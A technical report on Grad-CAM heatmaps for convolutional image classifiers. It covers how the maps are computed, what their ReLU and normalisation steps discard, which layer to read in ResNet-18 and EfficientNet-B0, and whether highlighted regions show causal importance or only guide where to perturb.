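# Grad-CAM maps as a guide to which image regions to perturb, and as evidence of causal importance

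## Image classifiers, heatmaps and the practice of perturbing a highlighted region

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) draws a heatmap over an image to mark the places that raised a classifier's score for a chosen class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers of the 2010s. It is very widely used, and Omae and Takahashi (2025), in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers*, counted 31,032 citations of the Grad-CAM paper by July 2025, compared with 13,409 for CAM, the older method it generalises.

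Many researchers use a Grad-CAM heatmap to choose which part of an image to perturb. They blur or blank the pixels under its bright region and record how the classifier's output changes. Whether the heatmap is suited to this use depends on what it measures, which depends on how the classifier computes a score from the pixels.

### From pixels to class scores

A colour image is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned weights, called a filter, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and writes the sum into one cell of a new grid, called a feature map (or channel). Each filter produces its own feature map. Because the same filter passes over the whole image, when a pattern shifts in the image, the response to it shifts in the feature map too. The textbook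 *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) calls this equivariance to translation, and it is why a feature map still holds information about where things are.

After a convolution, the network typically sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU, and every few layers it shrinks the grids. Later layers therefore have fewer cells, each of which draws on a larger patch of the image. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examined which image patches most strongly activated individual feature maps in a network with five convolutional layers. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to edges of particular colours, and third-layer maps to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer maps responded to dog faces and birds' legs, and fifth-layer maps to whole objects in varied poses. Some maps behaved oddly, including one in the fifth layer that responded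 to the grass behind the objects and not to the objects themselves.

The network then has to turn its last stack of feature maps into one number per class. Many classifiers do so by global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by its mean. *Network In Network* (2013) proposed this as a substitute for the large fully connected layers of earlier designs, partly because averaging discards position and so makes the output more robust to shifts of the object. A final linear layer multiplies each mean by a learned weight and adds up the results:

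$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \bar{A}^k$$

Here $\bar{A}^k$ is the mean of the $k$-th feature map, $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects it to class $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The result $S_c$ is the class score, or logit. Finally, the softmax exponentiates all the scores and divides each exponential by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one.

This report uses two networks of this design as running examples. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-18, which has shortcut connections that carry a block's input past the block and add it to the output. ResNet-18 reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to 512 feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. PyTorch's *resnet18* page lists 11.7 million parameters and 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes.

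In *EfficientNet*, Tan and Le (2019) used an automated search to design EfficientNet-B0 to be accurate with little computation. It ends in 1,280 feature maps, also of 7 by 7 cells. Its squeeze-and-excitation units rescale whole channels according to their averages over the grid. It has 5.3 million parameters, fewer than half as many as ResNet-18, and reaches 77.7% on the same benchmark according to PyTorch's *efficientnet_b0* page.

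### What a gradient of a class score measures

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value or each cell of a chosen layer. Each slope is the rate at which the score would change if the corresponding number alone rose very slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used to train networks, computes all the slopes together by working backwards from the output.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, explain the use of gradients by way of a simpler model. If the score were a plain weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each weight would tell how much its pixel mattered. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to a given image $I_0$ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

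$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

A large entry in $w$ thus marks a pixel where a small change would move the score a lot.

The approximation holds only near $I_0$. Suppose a network's score for "tiger" rises with the amount of visible stripe up to some level, then stays flat. On a picture with more stripe than that, the slope is zero, yet painting over all the stripes would lower the score. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review of 57 papers on methods of this family, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) list such saturation among the methods' weaknesses and write that gradients measure "local sensitivity, not necessarily causal contribution". Blanking out a region is a large change, so the slope at the original image may predict its effect badly.

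The choice of which output to differentiate also matters. Simonyan and colleagues used the class score before the softmax, as Grad-CAM later did, because a class's probability can rise simply because another class's score falls. For example, if two classes have scores of 10 and 8, the softmax gives the first a probability of 0.88. If the second score falls to 5, that probability rises to 0.99, even though the first score hasn't changed.

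### Saliency maps, in one pass or in hundreds

A saliency map gives each location in an image a number meant to show how much that location matters to a particular output. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs in one backward pass, taking the largest absolute gradient across the three colour channels at each pixel.

Occlusion tests a region's importance more directly, by covering it and rerunning the classifier. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and mapped the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. In a picture of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face made the probability drop sharply, and with the face hidden and a ball still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". They also tracked the fifth-layer feature map with the strongest response in each picture. In a picture of a car, that map responded most to the lettering on the bodywork,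 while the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. In another picture, the strongest map responded to human faces, although the output depended on the dog. The strength of an activation is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the prediction, which is one reason to weight activations by gradients, as Grad-CAM does.

The advantage of occlusion is that each value in its map is a measured change in output. Bau (2024) notes two drawbacks in *Salience Maps*. The choice of what to cover the image with, and in what shape, is arbitrary, and the method is slow because testing a single image takes hundreds of runs of the network. For example, a 32-pixel square that moves across a 224-pixel image in steps of 8 pixels has 25 positions along each side, which makes 625 forward passes.

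Grad-CAM needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass, which can stop at a late convolutional layer, the target layer, because the method doesn't use gradients at the pixels. It averages the gradients at the target layer to get a weight for each feature map, then adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part. The result is coarse, with the same few cells as the target layer, but it distinguishes between classes much better than pixel gradients do. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" covers only the cat and the map for "boxer" covers only the dog, whereas a pixel-level method gives nearly identical pictures for the two classes. This makes the Grad-CAM map more useful for choosing a region to alter, even though it is less sharp.

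Published timings bear out the difference in cost, though its size varies a great deal with the set-up:

- Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Occlusion*, wanted faster maps for a prostate cancer detector so that pathologists could check new versions of the model sooner. Occlusion took 1.06 seconds per tile of a tissue slide. Four single-pass methods, among them two close relatives of Grad-CAM, took between 0.04 and 0.11 seconds. Switching to one of those relatives cut the time for all 87 slides from 3.3 days to 2 hours.
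- *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) gives 0.02 seconds per image for Grad-CAM on ResNet-18 and 238 seconds for occlusion. This is an extreme gap, and the comparison reads the Grad-CAM map at the network's first layer, which is not where people normally read it.
- *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Score-CAM, a method that masks the image with each feature map in turn and so needs one forward pass per channel. On EfficientNet-B1, the next size up from B0, the times were 0.9 and 7.5 seconds.

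For a single photograph, the time saved may be no more than a second, as in the prostate study, so someone with one puzzling image to explain could simply run the occlusion. Speed starts to matter with thousands of tiles, a training set or a video stream.

### The four-step pipeline

The practice that combines the two approaches uses the cheap map to choose a region and then spends a few forward passes on perturbing it. It has four steps:

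1. Compute the Grad-CAM map for a class.
2. Threshold it to get a mask, the set of pixels to alter.
3. Perturb the pixels inside the mask and leave the rest alone.
4. Run the network again and measure how the output has changed.

In symbols, let $x$ be the image, $p(x)$ a fully perturbed copy of it (blurred all over, say), and $m$ the mask, with 1 for pixels inside and 0 for pixels outside. The altered image and the measured effect are

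$$x' = m \odot p(x) + (1 - m) \odot x, \qquad \Delta_c = S_c(x) - S_c(x')$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A positive $\Delta_c$ means that the perturbation lowered the class score.

*PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026) presents a tool for testing driver-assistance software that can use Grad-CAM maps to choose which image regions to perturb. By default, the tool computes a Grad-CAM map, enlarges it to the size of the camera frame and rescales its values to between 0 and 1. The user can then select all pixels above a fixed value, the top or bottom few per cent, or the same number of pixels at random. The tool removes small specks from the resulting mask and applies noise, blur or another distortion inside it. The measured output is the driving system's behaviour, which in simulation includes collisions and lane departures. The simulator runs at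 30 frames per second, which limits the time available to compute each map, so the tool can reuse a mask over several frames.

Others use the map to alter training images. *CAM-Guided Saliency Cutout and Image-Based Malware Classification* (2026) studies classifiers that recognise malware from images of its code. The usual method cuts a random square out of each image to make training harder. The study instead uses class activation maps to select the square from either a high-saliency or a low-saliency area.

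### A guide to where to perturb, or evidence of a cause

Perturbing the region that a Grad-CAM map highlights can rest on two different claims, which papers often conflate. One is that the map is a useful guide to where to perturb. The other is that the map is itself evidence that the highlighted region caused the prediction. Selvaraju and colleagues describe their maps as highlighting the important regions for predicting a concept, and "important" is compatible with either claim.

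A Grad-CAM map is useful as a guide if perturbing the regions it highlights generally changes the output more than perturbing random regions of the same size. The map takes little computation, so it can be wrong about many images and still save effort. The fourth step exposes a bad pick, because perturbing that region barely changes the output. *Don't Just Look, Intervene* (2026) separates guidance from evidence in this way for models that answer questions about images. One component proposes regions, and a separate step perturbs each one and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. The procedure keeps selecting regions until no remaining candidate lowers that confidence. It only requires that the proposals include some good regions.

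A Grad-CAM map has to be more reliable when it serves as evidence of causal importance than when it only guides the choice of regions to perturb, because the conclusion then rests on the map before anyone has changed a pixel. Leonhard and colleagues write that the map highlights the pixels that the network "relies on most", and the malware study describes its high-saliency squares in much the same words. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of the field for tissue diagnosis, rejects this inference, arguing that a region can receive a high value because it correlates with the feature that drives the prediction, without driving it. The review therefore calls for a perturbation test before anyone claims that a highlighted region influenced the output, and even a positive result holds only for the kind of perturbation used. Further tests are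 needed to show whether the region was necessary for the prediction or sufficient on its own.

The measurement in the fourth step will reveal when the map has highlighted a region that has no effect. But if the map fails to highlight a region that matters, the error will go unnoticed unless someone also perturbs regions the map did not select.

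## How Grad-CAM computes a map

Several steps of the Grad-CAM calculation discard information, and more than one of them can remove a region from the map even though it affects the classifier's output. Grad-CAM is based on a simpler method that works only on networks ending in global average pooling.

### From CAM to Grad-CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced that method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM). In such a network, averaging and weighting give the same class score in either order, so one can weight the feature maps first, add them up cell by cell, and average at the end. Stopping just before the averaging leaves a grid:

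$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_k^c \, A_{ij}^k$$

Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ is the final-layer weight, as before. A cell's value is high when the feature maps that favour the class are active there. For a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" highlighted the rounded top and the map for "palace" highlighted the flat lower part.

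ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0 already have the pooling that CAM needs. AlexNet and VGG, two popular networks of the time, had large fully connected layers instead. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with a new convolutional layer followed by average pooling and a linear layer, then fine-tuned the result on 1.3 million images. This raised the share of images whose top-scoring class was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. The resulting map also explains the rebuilt network, not the original.

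Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to explain existing networks without rebuilding or retraining them, including networks that write captions or answer questions about images. They hoped the explanations would help researchers find the causes of errors and help users judge how far to trust a model. They thought a good visual explanation should separate the chosen class from everything else in the image and also show fine detail. Grad-CAM does only the first, so they added detail by multiplying its map by a pixel-level gradient picture, and called the product Guided Grad-CAM.

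Their main change to CAM was to replace the final-layer weights with averaged gradients, which exist for any network that backpropagation can handle.

### The seven steps

1. Choose a class $c$, run the network on the image, and take the class score $S_c$ before the softmax.
2. Backpropagate from $S_c$ to the target layer. This gives one gradient for every cell of every feature map.
3. Average the gradients of each feature map over its grid to get a single weight for that map.
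4. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results cell by cell.
5. Set negative cells to zero (the ReLU).
6. Normalise the grid, usually so that its values run from 0 to 1.
7. Upsample the grid to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of neighbouring cells.

Steps 2 and 3 give the weights, and steps 4 and 5 give the map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c \, A^k \right)$$

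Here $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid, which is 49 for both running examples, and $\partial S_c / \partial A_{ij}^k$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to one cell of feature map $k$. $A^k$ is the whole feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ is its weight for class $c$, and $L^c$ is the Grad-CAM map before normalisation.

On ResNet-18, step 2 produces 25,088 gradients (512 feature maps of 49 cells each). Averaging them within each map gives 512 weights, and the weighted sum of the maps has 49 values. On EfficientNet-B0, averaging reduces 62,720 gradients to 1,280 weights, and the weighted sum again has 49 values.

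Zeng, Kalaycioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Image-Level Acne Severity Grading via EfficientNet-B0 Transfer Learning and Grad-CAM*, apply these formulas unchanged to the last convolution of an EfficientNet-B0 that grades acne from photographs of faces. They treat a map concentrated on the cheeks and forehead as weak evidence that the classifier relies on relevant skin, and a map concentrated on hair or background as a warning even when the grade is correct.

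The class in step 1 doesn't have to be the one the network predicted. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, compares ResNet-18 maps for "tiger cat", "boxer" and "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network ranked as the least likely class. Cai holds that a good map for the orchid should avoid both animals.

Taking the score before the softmax also avoids a numerical problem. If $p_c$ is the probability of class $c$, its gradient at the target layer is

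$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} - \sum_d p_d \frac{\partial S_d}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right)$$

where $d$ runs over all the classes. When the network is almost certain of class $c$, the two terms in the bracket nearly cancel. When it has almost ruled the class out, the factor $p_c$ in front is close to zero. Either way the gradients nearly vanish, and *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) concludes that methods with this weakness, Grad-CAM among them, may do better with the score from before the softmax.

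### An example on a 2 by 2 grid

Suppose that a network's last layer has only two feature maps, each with four cells:

$$A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both have a mean of 1. The final layer weights the first mean by 1 and the second by −0.5 and adds no constant, so the class score is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$.

Raising any cell of the first feature map by a small amount raises its mean by a quarter of that amount. The gradient is therefore 0.25 in all four cells, and so is their average, $\alpha_1$. By the same reasoning $\alpha_2$ is −0.125. The weighted sum is

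$$0.25 \, A^1 - 0.125 \, A^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The ReLU sets the two negative cells to zero and keeps only the first cell:

$$L^c = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The largest value is already 1, so normalisation changes nothing. Bilinear upsampling to 4 by 4 pixels gives a top row of 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The third pixel belongs to a cell that counted against the class, but it still gets some colour because interpolation blends in the neighbouring cell's value.

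CAM would use the weights 1 and −0.5 directly, giving 4, −1, −1 and 0 for the four cells. These values are four times as large as Grad-CAM's, but dividing each map by its maximum removes the difference. An early version of the Grad-CAM paper stated that the two methods' weights were equal, and Selvaraju and colleagues added the missing factor of $1/Z$ in the journal version.

### What the weighted sum and the ReLU discard

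The finished map has three zeros. The bottom right cell is zero because it had no activation, and the other two are zero because their activation lowered the class score. If a change to the image removed the activation in the top right cell and left the other cells unchanged, the score would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, but someone who perturbed only the highlighted region would not discover this. In *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) make the general point that a cell in a CAM map can be zero because its value was negative, which has little to do with whether the output is insensitive to that place.

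Selvaraju and colleagues included the ReLU because they wanted only the features with a positive influence on the class, and they expected negative cells to belong mostly to other classes in the picture. This helped with finding objects, as their localisation error rose from 59.7% to 75.0% when they left the ReLU out. But other objects can still affect the score. If a dog lowers the score for "cat", covering the dog will raise it, but the "cat" map won't show this after the ReLU.

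Information is also lost one step earlier, when the weighted feature maps are added. If one feature map contributes 3 in a cell and another contributes −3, the sum is zero, the same as in an empty cell. However, a perturbation that removed only one of the two patterns these maps detect would change the score substantially.

There is a further difficulty with the signs. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, point out that a network's predictions don't determine them. Take the 2 by 2 example and add 1.5 to the weight of the second feature map, for this class and for every other class. All the class scores rise by the same amount, so the softmax gives exactly the same probabilities as before. Yet the weight for this class is now 1 instead of −0.5, and the weighted sum becomes

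$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Two cells that counted against the class now count in its favour. Subtracting 2 instead from every class's weight for the first feature map would make all the active cells negative, so the ReLU would output a blank map.

The map is still consistent with the class score, which has itself changed from 0.5 to 2. But it may be a poor account of the probability, which depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting one class's weighted sum from another's, before the ReLU, removes the arbitrary part. Training also limits the problem, since plain gradient descent on the usual loss doesn't change the sum of a feature map's weights over all classes.

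Oh and Noh's experiments leave it unclear how much the problem matters in practice. They trained a second output layer to make a separate yes-or-no decision for each class, which removes the freedom to shift all the scores together, and computed Grad-CAM maps from that layer. The share of ImageNet images with both the right class and a good bounding box rose from 37.0% to 44.7% on VGG-16, but fell slightly on ResNet-50, from 41.1% to 40.3%.

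### What normalisation discards

Kim and colleagues describe two ways to normalise a map $M$ with largest value $M_{\max}$ and smallest value $M_{\min}$:

$$\frac{\max(0, M)}{M_{\max}} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{M - M_{\min}}{M_{\max} - M_{\min}}$$

Dividing a map by its maximum gives the same result as min-max scaling when the smallest value is zero, as it usually is after the ReLU. The results differ when every cell supports the class. For example, dividing by the maximum leaves a map with the values 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 unchanged, while min-max scaling turns them into 1, 0.33, 0.33 and 0, which makes the weakest supporting cell look irrelevant.

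Software packages normalise the map differently. AiTLAS, a toolbox for satellite images, subtracts the minimum, divides by the new maximum and then resizes the map. The default normaliser in MONAI, a library for medical imaging, changes the minimum to 1 and the maximum to 0, so the strongest cell gets the lowest value. Anyone who selects values above 0.5 from such a map will perturb the wrong part of the image.

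Both formulas discard the absolute size of the values. In the 2 by 2 example, a second class with weights of 0.01 and −0.005 would score only 0.005. Its map would be a hundred times fainter than the first before normalisation and identical to it afterwards. A normalised value of 0.6 means 60% of that map's own peak and does not measure how strongly the image supports the class.

Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a cat and a dog very slightly, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.4 to about $10^{-20}$, but the Grad-CAM map for "boxer" still marked the dog. They count this as robustness to adversarial noise, which is fair if the aim is to find the dog. But it also means that someone trying to find out what drove the prediction can get a vivid map for a class the network gave almost no probability.

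Normalisation may be only part of the reason. A probability of $10^{-20}$ for "boxer" requires the "airliner" score to exceed the "boxer" score by about 46, but the "boxer" score itself could have stayed fairly high.

The size of a map's values before normalisation is useful. Selvaraju and colleagues showed this in another test, the pointing game, which checks whether the brightest point of a map falls on the right object. They added an option to reject a class as absent from the image if the map's maximum was below a threshold. This can work only on unnormalised maps, because normalisation sets every maximum to 1. Grad-CAM scored 70.6% on this version, against 60.3% for an earlier method called c-MWP. Storing the original maximum with the normalised map adds one number per image.

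Extreme values also make the other cells hard to tell apart. If one cell has a value of 10 and the others lie between 0.5 and 1, the others all end up at or below 0.1. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists this sensitivity to outliers as a weakness of CAM, and Grad-CAM shares it.

### Negated gradients and the word "counterfactual"

Some of the evidence that the ReLU removes is easy to recover. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a variant that reverses the sign of every gradient before averaging:

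$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_i \sum_j \left( - \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} \right)$$

The remaining steps stay the same. In the 2 by 2 example the weights become −0.25 and 0.125, and after the ReLU the map is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

These are the two cells that the ordinary map dropped. Normalisation then raises both to 1, so they look as strong as the supporting cell, although their values are only a quarter as large. Comparing the two maps side by side is therefore misleading unless they share a scale. On a photograph of a cat and a dog, the negated map for one animal should highlight features that count against it, such as those of the other animal.

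The variant uses the same image, activations and gradients as the ordinary map, with a minus sign added. Selvaraju and colleagues call the resulting maps counterfactual explanations, reasoning that removing what appears in the highlighted regions would make the model more confident in its prediction. Computing the maps doesn't involve running the network on an altered image, so their claim about removal is a hypothesis, and testing it would require perturbing the image.

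Other authors use "counterfactual" differently. *DiffCAM* (2025) uses "counterfactual explanation" for a technique distinct from Grad-CAM that looks for the nearest invented input that would get a different prediction. Kim and colleagues use "counterfactual attribution" for the difference between the maps of two classes, which shows why the model chose one class over the other and is computed without changing the image. AlRegib and Prabhushankar's lecture slides, *Visual Explainability* (2023), illustrate counterfactual explanation with the question "What if Bullmastiff was not in the image?" and list a method named CounterfactualCAM. When a paper reports a counterfactual map, it helps to check whether anyone changed an input to produce it.

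### The original localisation results

Much of the early evidence for Grad-CAM came from locating objects. In the ImageNet localisation challenge, a method has to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it. Selvaraju and colleagues kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. The networks were trained on class labels without any boxes. The table gives the error rates for VGG-16, where "top-5" means that a method may make five guesses.

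| Method | Localisation error, top-1 | Localisation error, top-5 | Classification error, top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.5% | 46.4% | 30.4% |
| CAM (rebuilt network) | 57.2% | 45.1% | 33.4% |
| Pixel gradients | 61.1% | 51.5% | 30.4% |
| c-MWP | 70.9% | 63.0% | 30.4% |

Grad-CAM had clearly lower localisation error than pixel gradients and c-MWP. Its error was slightly lower than CAM's with one guess and slightly higher with five. A wrong class also counts as a localisation error, and the network rebuilt for CAM misclassified more images. Among the images that each network classified correctly, Grad-CAM drew a good box for about 62% and CAM for about 64%. Grad-CAM's slight advantage with one guess therefore came from leaving the classifier intact, as it was designed to do, rather than from better maps. On GoogLeNet, which already ends in average pooling, the two methods had identical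 error rates, as expected when their maps differ only by a constant factor.

These results measure how well a map covers the object a person would draw a box around, but a classifier may rely on only part of that object or on something beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness separately, by comparing their maps with occlusion maps. Localisation can improve without the map becoming more faithful. In one of their design checks, replacing the gradients with their absolute values lowered the localisation error slightly, from 59.7% to 58.2%, even though this version treats a feature that lowers the class score as if it raised it.

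## Which layer to read, and when the map accounts exactly for the class score

For ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, the cells of a Grad-CAM map taken at the last convolutional stage, before the ReLU, add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Setting a cell to zero would lower the score by exactly that cell's value. This kind of faithfulness follows from what the network does after that layer, so it needs no experiment to confirm. It fails in many other networks, where the map can highlight places that have no influence on the output.

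### Why the last convolutional stage

Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layer as a compromise. Later convolutional layers respond to more meaningful features, such as parts of objects, but the fully connected layers that follow them discard the grid of positions. When they tried earlier convolutional layers, the maps got progressively worse, which they attributed to smaller receptive fields (a cell's receptive field is the set of input pixels that can affect it) and to features that are only local. In a 200-layer ResNet, maps from the last group of blocks located both the cat and the dog in a photograph, while maps from earlier groups with larger grids failed to locate the chosen animal.

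There is also a mathematical reason. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the weight of a feature map as a "partial linearization" of the network after the target layer, meaning that Grad-CAM replaces everything between that layer and the class score with a linear approximation. The approximation covers less of the network when the target layer is closer to the output, and in both running examples everything after the last stage is already linear.

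The code confirms this. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.resnet*, from the collection of vision models that comes with the PyTorch software library, passes the image through an initial convolution and pooling step and then through four stages, named layer1 to layer4. After layer4 come only average pooling, a step that flattens the result into a list, and one linear layer. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.efficientnet* has a similar ending. The convolutional part, called features, finishes with a block that does three things:

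- a 1 by 1 convolution, which mixes the channels within each cell and ignores the neighbouring cells, expands 320 channels to 1,280
- batch normalisation rescales and shifts each channel
- an activation function called SiLU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, produces the final values.

Average pooling, dropout and one linear layer follow. Dropout discards a random fifth of the averages during training and does nothing when the trained network classifies an image.

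Both networks halve the grid five times, so an image 224 pixels wide ends up 7 cells wide.

| Reading point | Channels | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer1 | 64 | 56 by 56 |
| ResNet-18, layer2 | 128 | 28 by 28 |
| ResNet-18, layer3 | 256 | 14 by 14 |
| ResNet-18, layer4 | 512 | 7 by 7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, last block but one | 320 | 7 by 7 |
| EfficientNet-B0, final features block | 1,280 | 7 by 7 |

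The last two rows have the same grid, so the size of a heatmap won't reveal which of the two blocks it came from.

*Advanced AI explainability for PyTorch* (Gildenblat and contributors, 2021), a popular software package for these methods, recommends the last block of layer4 for ResNet-18. For several families whose convolutional part is called features, including VGG and MobileNet, it recommends the last element of features. Its list doesn't include EfficientNet, but under the same rule the layer to use in PyTorch's version would be the final features block.

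### Traps in the code

Programs usually collect activations with a hook, a function that copies a layer's output while the network runs. A hook on the wrong layer causes no error, and the resulting heatmap can look reasonable.

In a ResNet, the phrase "last convolutional layer" is misleading. PyTorch's basic residual block runs a convolution, normalisation, a ReLU, a second convolution and a second normalisation, then adds the shortcut copy of the block's input and applies a final ReLU. Hooking the second convolution of the last block captures the output of the network's last convolution, but before the normalisation, shortcut addition and final ReLU.

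Reading the convolutional branch instead of the block's output can change the sign of a cell. Suppose that in one cell of a channel the branch outputs −1 and the shortcut adds 3, so the block outputs 2. If the channel has a positive weight for the class, this cell raises the class score. A map computed from the branch alone uses −1 there, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU removes it. The gradients also differ, because the block's final ReLU passes no gradient back through cells where its output is zero. The gradient inside the block therefore varies from cell to cell, and averaging it loses information.

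A similar problem arises with EfficientNet. Zeng and colleagues, who graded acne with EfficientNet-B0, read their maps at a layer named conv_head in timm, another library of image models. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.models.efficientnetb0.efficientnets* uses the same layer names and shows that conv_head is followed by a normalisation, then the activation function, then average pooling. The output of conv_head is therefore two operations too early. This may make little visible difference to a heatmap of a face, but the exact result below doesn't hold at that layer. In any library, the safe choice is to read the numbers that go directly into the average pooling.

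Zeng and colleagues warn that Grad-CAM code often contains a fixed layer name and fails silently or with only a warning when someone swaps in a different network. Their code looks up the network's output layer automatically, which determines which score to differentiate but not, by itself, which feature maps to read.

SiLU adds a complication of its own. It multiplies its input $x$ by a number between 0 and 1:

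$$\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = \frac{x}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Unlike ReLU, the SiLU activation in EfficientNet-B0 can give slightly negative outputs, down to about −0.28. In ResNet-18, no activation in the final feature maps is negative, so a channel with a negative class weight can only lower the score. In EfficientNet-B0, a slightly negative activation times a negative weight gives a positive contribution, so the absence of a pattern from a cell can slightly raise that cell's contribution to the score. Each such increase is tiny, but the contributions are summed over 1,280 channels. Zero is also not the lowest value an activation can take, which affects how to interpret setting a cell to zero.

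### The exact decomposition

With the averages written out over the 49 cells, the class score of both networks is

$$S_c = b_c + \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{49} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

As in the 2 by 2 example of the previous section, the gradient is the same in every cell of feature map $k$:

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{49}$$

Averaging 49 equal numbers changes nothing, so Grad-CAM's weight $\alpha_k^c$ is also $w_k^c / 49$. Write $G_{ij}^c$ for a cell of the map before the ReLU. Then

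$$G_{ij}^c = \frac{1}{49} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k, \qquad \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}^c = S_c - b_c$$

The second equation follows from summing the first over all 49 cells and comparing the result with the formula for the score. The signed map therefore divides the class score, minus its constant, exactly among the 49 cells.

Setting every channel to zero in only one of the 49 cells removes exactly that cell's terms from the score, and these add up to $G_{ij}^c$. If the value is 0.8, the score falls by 0.8, and if it is −0.3, the score rises by 0.3. Zeroing a group of cells lowers the score by the sum of their values. Gradients usually predict only the effect of small changes, but here they hold for changes of any size because the class score is linear in these activations. A network's response to a tiger's stripes may still level off, but only before the last feature maps.

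The 2 by 2 example bears this out. Its cells before the ReLU were

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and they add up to 0.5, which was the class score (the example had no constant). Setting the top left cell to zero removes all of the first feature map's activation and leaves only the second one's mean of 1, with a weight of −0.5. The score becomes −0.5, a fall of 1. The rise to 0.75 without the top right cell likewise matches that cell's value of −0.25.

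The cells of the usual heatmap no longer add up to the class score. After the ReLU, the example's cells add up to 1, which is twice the score. On a real image, normalisation then discards the scale too. Anyone who wants the exact figures has to save the grid, which is only 49 numbers per class, before both steps.

With the signed grids of two classes, one can also account for the choice between them. The difference between two class scores is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

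$$\log \frac{p_c}{p_d} = S_c - S_d = (b_c - b_d) + \sum_{i,j} \left( G_{ij}^c - G_{ij}^d \right)$$

A cell where the difference is 0.69 doubles the odds of class $c$ over class $d$. This version also avoids the arbitrary shift in weights that Oh and Noh described.

The decomposition can be used to test the code. The sum of the cells plus the constant should equal the class score, up to rounding, and each channel's gradient should be the same in all 49 cells. If either check fails, the hook is in the wrong place or the network doesn't end the way its user thought. Both checks are worth running because the sum can match the class score by accident.

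The result correctly describes cause and effect inside the network, but the cause is a set of activations, 512 for each cell of ResNet-18. Painting over a square of the photograph cannot zero them, because each cell depends on a large part of the image, not just one patch of pixels.

### When position matters to the final layer

The derivation relied on average pooling, which treats all positions alike. Some networks instead connect every cell of every feature map to the output with its own weight. In such a network, an activation might raise the class score at the top of the image but have no effect at the bottom.

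In a minimal example, one feature map has two cells, with activations of 3 and 3 and location weights of 2 and 0. The class score is $2 \times 3 + 0 \times 3 = 6$. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, 2 and 0, to get a weight of 1 for the whole feature map. The resulting map is (3, 3), so half of its total is in the second cell, which contributes nothing to the score.

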